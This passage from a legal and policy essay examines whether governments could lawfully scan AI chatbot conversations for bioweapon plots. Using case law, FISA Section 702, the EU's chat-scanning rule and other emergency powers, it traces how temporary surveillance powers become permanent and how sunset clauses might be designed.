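The FBI would first need probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will produce evidence of a crime. A forecast that somebody will eventually misuse AI does not meet that standard, because it identifies no crime. An informant's credible report of an anthrax plot might meet it. Even then, the chance that any particular person among the 70,000 was involved would be tiny. The government argued in *Chatrie* that police need only probable cause to believe the company's database contains useful evidence. Defendants in these cases argue that police need a reason to suspect each person whose records they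 obtain. The Supreme Court has not chosen between these positions.

The warrant must also be particular, or specific enough to stop officers from rummaging through people's affairs. Courts disagree about what this requires of a reverse search, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* (2026). In *United States v. Smith* (2024), a federal appeals court in New Orleans rejected a geofence warrant because Google had to search 592 million accounts to find a few phones. That reasoning would probably rule out even the Sherlock Holmes warrant if OpenAI had to search every account to comply.

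Colorado's Supreme Court was more lenient in *People v. Seymour* (2023). Police investigating a fatal arson had asked Google who had searched for the house's address in the previous two weeks, and received five IP addresses. The court held that the narrow search terms made the intrusion reasonable, regardless of the database's size. This approach is more workable, since police learn almost nothing about accounts that do not match. But it would not justify the anthrax request, because far more people ask about anthrax than look up one house.

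If the informant had named a building as the target, the FBI could narrow its request to accounts whose users had discussed both anthrax and that building in the same two weeks. The company could first report how many accounts matched. If there were three, agents could read the relevant messages without names, then return to the judge before learning who wrote them. This would meet Jackson's objection in *Chatrie*. Removing names protects chat users only partly, though, since people often mention their jobs, families or streets.

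Ohm (2026), in *Limiting Reverse Searches in the Stored Communications Act*, argues that the Act probably does not authorise reverse searches. He proposes that Congress ban them by default and at first allow only geofence searches, with a limit on how many people police may identify. This would block even the three-account search. A further exception for specific mass-casualty plots, with a similar limit, seems justified.

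Judges need to scrutinize these searches strictly before approving them, because most people whose records are searched have no practical remedy afterwards. The rule that excludes illegally obtained evidence helps only people who face prosecution, and even then the good-faith exception often allows the evidence to be used.

### Emergencies and special needs

Police may search without a warrant in exigent circumstances, when waiting for a judge would put lives at risk. The *Chatrie* majority said its ruling did not cast doubt on this exception for geofence searches. The exception would clearly allow police to search the account of someone who has written that he will release a pathogen tonight.

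The emergency exception to the warrant requirement is much harder to use if an attack is two weeks away, because a judge can often approve a warrant within hours. In *Missouri v. McNeely* (2013), the Supreme Court refused to treat every drink-driving case as an emergency, even though alcohol steadily disappears from the blood. By the same reasoning, a biological threat is not an emergency just because it is grave. Even in an emergency, police must have good grounds to think the records will help, and a list of 70,000 names would be little use to officers with only a few hours to find an attacker. The search must also end when the danger does.

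The Stored Communications Act also allows, but does not require, a company to disclose content if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury and that disclosure can't wait. OpenAI disclosed data in response to one of the ten emergency requests it received in the second half of 2025, though the figures do not show how urgent the other nine were.

To search many people's chats, a government would more likely rely on the special needs doctrine, under which the Supreme Court upheld the railway drug tests. These searches can be lawful without individual suspicion, but their main purpose must be something other than ordinary crime control. In *Vernonia School District v. Acton* (1995), the Court also upheld drug tests for school athletes. In *Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000), it struck down police roadblocks set up to find drugs, but said that a suitably tailored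 roadblock to stop an imminent terrorist attack would almost certainly be lawful. In *MacWade v. Kelly* (2006), a federal appeals court upheld random bag searches on the New York subway without requiring evidence of a specific plot.

These cases help a government trying to prevent mass death, but they allowed only limited searches. Subway passengers saw the checkpoint and could refuse the search and leave, and officers looked for explosives without reading people's papers. A search of stored chats would expose users' words without their knowledge. The government would also need evidence of a real danger. In *Chandler v. Miller* (1997), the Supreme Court rejected drug tests for political candidates because Georgia could not show that drug use among its politicians was a problem. If the FBI used the names to build prosecutions, the search would probably be unconstitutional for the same reason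 as the hospital's drug tests in *Ferguson*.

The closest equivalent to the subway search would be an announced check on new requests to a specialised biology tool. Users could decline the check by not using the tool, and the screening software would scan only for signs of weapons work.

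## How emergency measures become permanent, and what prevents it

A government that starts scanning chatbot conversations during a crisis will probably promise to stop when the crisis ends. Governments have kept some such promises, but a temporary power can become permanent in at least four ways. A legislature can keep renewing it or move it into ordinary law. Officials can use it for purposes that nobody debated. Or the power can end while the data and working practices it produced remain.

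### Repeated renewal

Israel's provisional legislature declared a state of emergency on 19 May 1948, five days after independence, and it has remained in force ever since. The Knesset, Israel's parliament, now has to renew it at least once a year. Israel has fought many wars since 1948, but ministers have also used laws that depend on the emergency for ordinary economic regulation, including rules on making ice cream. A civil rights group challenged the emergency in 1999. The Supreme Court dismissed the case in 2012, partly because the government had begun to replace the laws that depend on the emergency.

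The US Congress passed section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008 with an expiry date at the end of 2012, but repeated extensions kept it in force for almost 18 years. It let intelligence agencies make American companies hand over the messages of foreigners abroad without a court order for each person. The agencies also obtained messages that Americans exchanged with those foreigners. Congress renewed the power in 2012, 2018 and 2024. In April 2026 a five-year renewal and an 18-month renewal both failed in the House, so Congress extended it only to 30 April (Michigan Public, 2026). A second extension, described in Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026), lasted until 12 June, when the power lapsed.

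Surveillance under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) continued after the section's repeal. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders remain valid until they expire, and that a secret court reportedly approved a year of surveillance in March. When that year ends, agencies will generally need a separate order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

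In November the attorney general and the heads of national intelligence and the CIA asked Congress to restore FISA Section 702. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that by 18 November legislators had not decided whether to attach the restoration to the annual defence bill. If Congress does not act before January, the incoming Democratic majority would probably demand stronger warrant rules for searches of Americans' messages, according to Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026).

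The government has a serious case for renewing section 702. It says more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information collected under the section (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). That shows how much officials use the information, but not how much of it they could have obtained with individual orders. The lapse hasn't tested this either, because the agencies can still collect messages under the March approval.

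The European Union's temporary rule on scanning private messages is a closer model for AI. Since 2021 it has let webmail and messaging companies voluntarily search for child abuse material, as an exception to the EU's law on confidential communications. EU lawmakers meant it to last until they agreed on a permanent law. The Commission proposed one in May 2022, and lawmakers are still negotiating it.

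| Date | Decision | End date |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | The EU adopts the temporary rule | 3 August 2024 |
| April 2024 | Lawmakers extend it | 3 April 2026 |
| March 2026 | The European Parliament rejects a further extension | The rule lapses on 3 April 2026 |
| July 2026 | Lawmakers bring the rule back, without encrypted messages | 3 April 2028 |
| November 2026 | The Council presidency proposes an indefinite exception | None, if lawmakers agree |

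Parliament rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026). It had wanted a shorter, narrower extension, until August 2027. The revived rule in the Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the European Parliament's second reading* (2026) excludes end-to-end encrypted messages. The proposal for an indefinite exception comes from an internal paper of 27 November, described in heise online's *Chat scanning*. Negotiators hope to finish on 8 December.

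Child protection groups want a lasting law because each deadline creates uncertainty. The Internet Watch Foundation told Ireland, which is leading the talks, that children's safety is at risk without a prompt agreement (O'Keeffe, 2026, *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*). The groups have a point, since child abuse won't end on a set date. But according to the preamble to the July rule, even voluntary scanning interferes with every user's privacy, so the exception is limited to the time lawmakers need for the permanent law. If lawmakers make the exception permanent, they can no longer defend it as a stopgap.

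### Absorption into ordinary law

France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of 13 November 2015, and parliament extended it six times. On 14 July 2016 President François Hollande announced that it would end later that month. That evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people, and parliament extended the emergency instead.

France's state of emergency ended on 1 November 2017, just after a new security law put milder versions of its main powers into the ordinary legal code. The law let officials close places of worship, set up security zones, confine a suspect to one municipality and search homes. Parliament set these powers to expire at the end of 2020, extended them to July 2021 and then made them permanent.

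The new versions were milder in some respects. Police now needed a judge's approval before searching a home, and a suspect confined to a municipality could still go to work. But the French government no longer had to show that an emergency threatened the nation, or explain itself to the Council of Europe, which removed the main reason to end the powers.

The same 2021 law made another experiment permanent. Since 2015, France had allowed its intelligence services to run algorithms on telecoms customers' data to look for signs of terrorism. The EU Court of Justice restricted this automated analysis in 2020. Parliament had extended the trial repeatedly before the 2021 law, and in 2024 it began a new trial that also covers foreign interference. A classifier that looked for biological weapons in chats could easily follow the same path, with each step seeming modest compared with the one before.

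Section 702 also began outside ordinary law. After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush secretly ordered wiretapping without warrants, and newspapers revealed it in 2005. Mother Jones describes the 2008 law that created Section 702 as a way to legalise that programme after the fact. A supporter could reply that Congress brought a lawless practice under a court's supervision. Both are accurate, which is why absorbing an emergency power into ordinary law is hard to judge. A statute usually adds safeguards, but it also settles whether the state should have the power at all.

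### New purposes

Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed in October 2001, let the FBI demand business records for terrorism and espionage investigations. In 2006 the secret surveillance court accepted that this could cover the phone records of almost every American. The public learned this only in 2013, from the intelligence contractor Edward Snowden, so most voters could not have known what Congress was renewing when it extended the section several times before then. In 2014 an independent federal board reported that it had found no case in which the phone records made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation.

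Within two weeks of the Paris attacks, France was using its emergency powers against climate activists. Officials confined about two dozen of them to their homes or neighbourhoods around the December climate summit, including the brothers Cédric and Joël Domenjoud. The European Court of Human Rights' *Judgment concerning France* (2024) records that, of the two brothers, only Joël won his case, in May 2024, more than eight years after the summit. The ruling may deter the next government, but it came too late for him to protest at the summit.

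In 2020 Singapore's ministers assured people that the government would use data from its TraceTogether app only to trace coronavirus infections. In January 2021 the government admitted that police could also demand the data for criminal investigations, and had already done so in a murder case. After a public outcry, parliament limited police use to seven categories of serious crime. The ministers' assurance had failed because the law on police powers overrode it. If ministers promised that chat scanning would look only for weapons of mass destruction, users would need that promise in a statute that also banned using the data as evidence of anything else.

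Searches under section 702 have spread too. More than two dozen groups allege that agencies abused it to spy on protesters, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*. A surveillance court opinion published in 2023 confirms that the FBI searched for the donors. Congress also openly widened the purpose in 2024 to include international drug trafficking. Supporters could argue that drugs kill far more Americans than terrorism does, but the same argument could extend a scan for weapons to almost any serious crime.

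### Data and practices that remain

When a power ends, the state usually keeps what it has collected. Section 702's lapse did not require agencies to delete the messages in their databases. The executive can also look for another way to continue collecting. According to the Congressional Research Service, in June 2026 two senior Republican senators asked the secretary of state to have intelligence agencies draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap the lapse left.

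The controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 show how a practice can outlast the order that prompted it. The Commerce Department lifted its licence requirement after 18 days, but the promises Anthropic made in return have no published end date, so a future administration will inherit them.

AI makes it harder to undo a search by deleting the records. If a company trains a better classifier on conversations its old one flagged, and a court later orders the company to delete those conversations, the new classifier will still carry patterns it learned from them. Deleting the classifier too might make the service less safe, but keeping it lets the company benefit from a search that may have been unlawful. A scanning law should settle this before the company trains anything.

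### Powers that did end

Section 215 lapsed on 15 March 2020. The House and Senate each passed a renewal, but the versions differed, President Trump threatened a veto, and House leaders gave up. The National Security Agency had already abandoned the narrower phone records programme that Congress created in 2015, which had cost about $100 million and produced little useful intelligence. The expiry date gave opponents a chance to block renewal, and the programme's poor results made that easier. Even so, the FBI could keep using section 215 in investigations that had begun before it lapsed.

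Many pandemic powers also ended. Most of the temporary provisions in Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 expired in March 2022, and the US Congress ended the national emergency over COVID-19 in April 2023, a month earlier than President Biden had planned. Governments had closed schools and kept families apart, so people noticed these powers every day and wanted them gone. Some powers did last, such as the public health powers that Scotland's parliament made permanent in 2022.

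The June controls on Anthropic's models ended even faster, and for similar reasons. They cut off paying customers overnight, one customer sued, and the company could negotiate with officials the next morning. People whose conversations are scored by a classifier have none of these advantages, because they don't lose access to a product and don't know they have been scored.

### Is there a ratchet?

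Lawyers have argued for decades about whether emergencies permanently reduce liberty. Oren Gross's *Chaos and Rules* (2003) disputes the assumption that a country can keep emergencies separate from normal life. It argues that emergencies last longer than expected, officials and judges get used to new powers, and each measure becomes the starting point for the next. Gross suggests that officials facing a true catastrophe should sometimes act openly outside the law and ask the public to approve or punish them afterwards, so that the law does not have to be expanded to permit what they did.

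Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, two American law professors, replied in *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003) that nobody had shown a general ratchet, in which each crisis permanently removes some liberty. If there were one, Americans should have very little liberty left. Governments do lift wartime restrictions. The United States released the Japanese Americans it had interned during the Second World War, and its courts now protect political speech far better than they did during the First World War. Posner and Vermeule also argued that a power may survive because it turned out to be useful, so its survival is not evidence of a mistake.

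Airport screening is an emergency measure that became permanent and that few people want to end. In December 1972, after a wave of hijackings, an emergency federal rule required American airlines to screen every passenger.

The cases above suggest that Posner and Vermeule are right to doubt a universal ratchet, but that Gross's worry fits surveillance quite well. Internment, lockdowns and product bans impose heavy burdens that their victims can see. A database affects each person very little from day to day, while an agency that uses it will defend it at every renewal. Section 215 is the main exception, and it ended only after a leak made it public. Secrecy also weakens Gross's solution, because the public cannot approve or punish a scan it doesn't know about.

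Courts may fail to stop this drift. Daniella Lock's *Strasbourg's Open Door to Normalisation in National Security Adjudication* (2026) criticises the European Court of Human Rights for an approach that lets exceptional security measures become normal. Duroy and Scheinin make a similar criticism of the bulk interception rulings. Van Ark and Gherbaoui, in *Excessive Judicial Deference as Rule of Law Backsliding*, find a trend towards deference in both national and international courts.

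In *Terheş v. Romania* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights held that Romania's pandemic lockdown had not deprived the applicant of his liberty, so the strict rules on detention did not apply. Romania therefore did not have to rely on a temporary derogation. The court's interpretation does not lapse when the emergency ends, and Strasbourg Observers (2021) objected that governments could use the same reasoning to defend similar measures in other crises, such as terrorism, where the danger is easier to exaggerate.

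The European Court of Human Rights has also ruled against governments, finding for Joël Domenjoud in 2024 and condemning Russia's storage law in *Podchasov*. But it seems better at catching a measure that has strayed from its purpose than at asking whether a well-run programme should still exist. A scanning law for AI with good paperwork could therefore survive a challenge in Strasbourg long after the evidence for it had weakened.

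### Do expiry dates lead to real review?

A sunset clause ends a law or power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Its supporters expect legislators to review the evidence again once the panic has faded. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* (2026) described section 702's approaching expiry as a chance for Congress to take an active part in oversight.

The evidence from several countries is mixed, and most of it consists of case studies. McGarrity, Gulati and Williams concluded in *Sunset Clauses in Australian Anti-Terror Laws* (2012) that the clauses had rarely led to careful review. Australia's later decision to extend control orders supports their conclusion. Australia introduced these orders, which restrict people whom a court has not convicted, in 2005 with a ten-year limit. In 2012 the government's independent monitor recommended repealing most of the scheme,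 but Parliament extended it in 2014, a year before it was due to expire.

British MPs had to vote on the Coronavirus Act every six months, but in September 2020 they got only 90 minutes of debate and had to keep or reject the temporary provisions as a whole. MPs kept the provisions by 330 votes to 24. Few would have ended sick pay rules in a pandemic to object to a police power in the same Act.

In Canada, by contrast, the House of Commons voted 159 to 124 in 2007 to let two anti-terrorism powers expire. One allowed preventive arrest and the other compulsory questioning before a judge, and police had hardly used either. Parliament brought both back in 2013.

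Section 702 shows why legislators can debate a power for months without learning much about it. Congress made 56 changes when it renewed the law in 2024, but two years later supporters and critics could not agree on what the resulting figures showed, according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit* (2026). The FBI director told Congress that over 99% of the bureau's searches complied with the rules. However, Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* reports that agencies had used filtering tools to look at Americans' messages without logging this as a search, so the figure would have left those cases out. In April 2026, the leaders of the Senate intelligence committee asked the government to publish the surveillance court's March order within 15 days. The government had not published it by 22 June, ten days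 after the law lapsed.

Renewal votes can also depend on unrelated issues. CyberScoop reported that the three-year renewal the House passed in April depended on a promise to ban a digital currency issued by the central bank, and that the Senate refused to take it up. EPIC's *FISA Section 702 almost certain to expire after House votes against extension* (2026) blames House leaders for refusing to hold votes on bills that would have renewed the power with reforms.

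The EU's rule on scanning messages has a better record, at least on changes to the text. Parliament used the 2026 deadline to keep encrypted messages out. But in December 2023 the European Commission reported that companies and governments had not supplied enough data to reach a definite conclusion on whether the rule was proportionate, and lawmakers extended it four months later.

An expiry date gives opponents bargaining power, and sometimes they use it well. But the date leads to a real review only if legislators can see independent evidence, change individual provisions and let the power end without immediate chaos. Section 702 may come close to meeting the last condition in March 2027, because agencies could still seek individual orders without it.

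### A danger with no end date

Nobody can expect a clear end to the threat of catastrophic AI misuse, whereas floods recede and even long wars usually end with an agreement. Models will probably keep improving, and the weights of dangerous models cannot be recalled once they are public, so a government could honestly say every year that the threat had grown.

Even ten years without an attack would be weak evidence of how high the annual risk is. If a legislature reviewed a scanning law after three years without an attack, supporters would say the scanning had worked, critics would say it had been unnecessary, and the record would be consistent with both claims.

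Some people argue that the powers should be permanent from the start, and the argument is a good one for powers to supervise developers. Aviation and nuclear safety laws have no expiry dates because the dangers they address are lasting and the inspections intrude little on the public. A legislature that passed a permanent law for AI would at least have to defend it as a normal part of government, without relying on the urgency of a crisis.

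The argument is much weaker for bulk monitoring of users. The EU court allows general retention and automated analysis only for a limited time, but this threat never ends. The time limit would be meaningless if a government could renew the same order forever. But if judges refused a renewal only because the danger had lasted too long, they might end the monitoring just as models became more capable.

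The danger could still fall if companies that make DNA to order screened every customer, or if vaccines became much faster to produce, because either would reduce what an attacker gains from a chatbot. A legislature can list in advance the developments that would weaken its case for scanning, even if it can't predict when the risk will end.

### Designing a power that can end

Countries differ most in who has to act to keep an emergency going.

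| System | First limit | Who can extend it |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa's constitution | 21 days | The National Assembly, for up to three months at a time |
| US National Emergencies Act | One year | The president alone |
| Leading proposals to reform the US Act | 30 days | Congress, for up to a year at a time |

South Africa wrote its rules on states of emergency after apartheid governments had abused emergency powers, and the rules make an emergency harder to extend over time. A majority of the National Assembly can approve the first extension, but later ones need 60% of its members, after a public debate, so the government has to win over more of its opponents. Courts can also rule on whether the emergency is valid.

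South Africa's government avoided these rules during the pandemic by declaring a state of disaster under an ordinary statute, which let a minister extend it month by month without a vote in parliament. The state of disaster lasted from March 2020 to April 2022. A strict emergency clause does little to limit a government if a looser law offers similar powers. An AI scanning law would therefore have to be the only legal basis for compulsory scanning, or officials could turn to another statute when the scanning law expired.

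American law makes it easy to prolong an emergency. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents routinely do. The emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 is still in force. Congress could originally end an emergency by a vote of both houses, but a 1983 Supreme Court decision made that method unconstitutional. Congress now has to pass a resolution that the president can veto, as President Trump did in 2019 when Congress tried to end his emergency over the Mexican border.

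Reformers in both parties want to reverse this, so that an emergency ends after 30 days unless Congress approves it. Their bills would affect AI less than they seem to. The ARTICLE ONE Act, a leading version from 2019, exempted emergencies under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law presidents use for sanctions. The Commerce Department's proposal for identity checks on cloud customers rested on such an emergency, which President Obama declared over foreign hacking in April 2015 and later presidents renewed. The exemption makes sense for sanctions that may last for decades against a hostile state, but less sense for a duty on American companies to identify their customers.

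The expiry date matters for ordinary legislation too. The June 2026 draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act includes a three-year expiry. Three years gives an agency time to hire staff and collect data, so it would suit rules for developers. It is too long for a first attempt at scanning conversations, since models could change several times before legislators had to vote on renewal. Six months or a year would be better at first, with longer renewals only if the evidence supported them.

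Lawmakers also need the evidence early enough to use it. Under the EU's revived scanning rule, the Commission must report on proportionality 18 months after the rule took effect, in early 2028. The rule expires on 3 April 2028, so lawmakers will have only about two months to read the report, negotiate and vote. They took more than three months over the last extension and still missed the deadline. A report due a year before expiry would make a considered decision much more likely.

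Under the same EU rule, companies may keep suspected abuse material for no longer than is strictly necessary, and never for more than 12 months after identifying it. They must also publish their error rates. An AI scanning law could copy both provisions, but it shouldn't require companies to delete everything on the day the power ends, because someone the software wrongly flagged may need the record to sue. A sealed copy that only a court can open, and that an independent body destroys after a fixed period, would protect that person without leaving police an archive to search.

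Some would prefer to tie the power to what models can do, but capability rarely falls, so a trigger based on it alone would switch the power on and leave it on. Under such a trigger, scanning might begin when independent tests show that a model gives novices substantial help with a biological weapon, and end when they no longer show this. A developer or court can check the test, which makes it better than a forecast, but the technical justification would also make the trigger look more objective than Israel's annual vote. A fixed computing threshold has a similar flaw, since cheaper chips would bring more and more ordinary companies under it without any new decision by the legislature.

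A better trigger would depend on what the scanning adds. The power could end automatically at each review unless an independent body found that the monitored models still offered help attackers could not get from models run on their own computers. The body would also have to find that the scanning had caught real dangers that warrants and audits had missed. If the scanning had found nothing, the power might still deserve one more short renewal if new tests showed a sharp rise in risk. After that, the government should have to persuade the legislature to pass a new law, and explain why it expected further scanning to do better.
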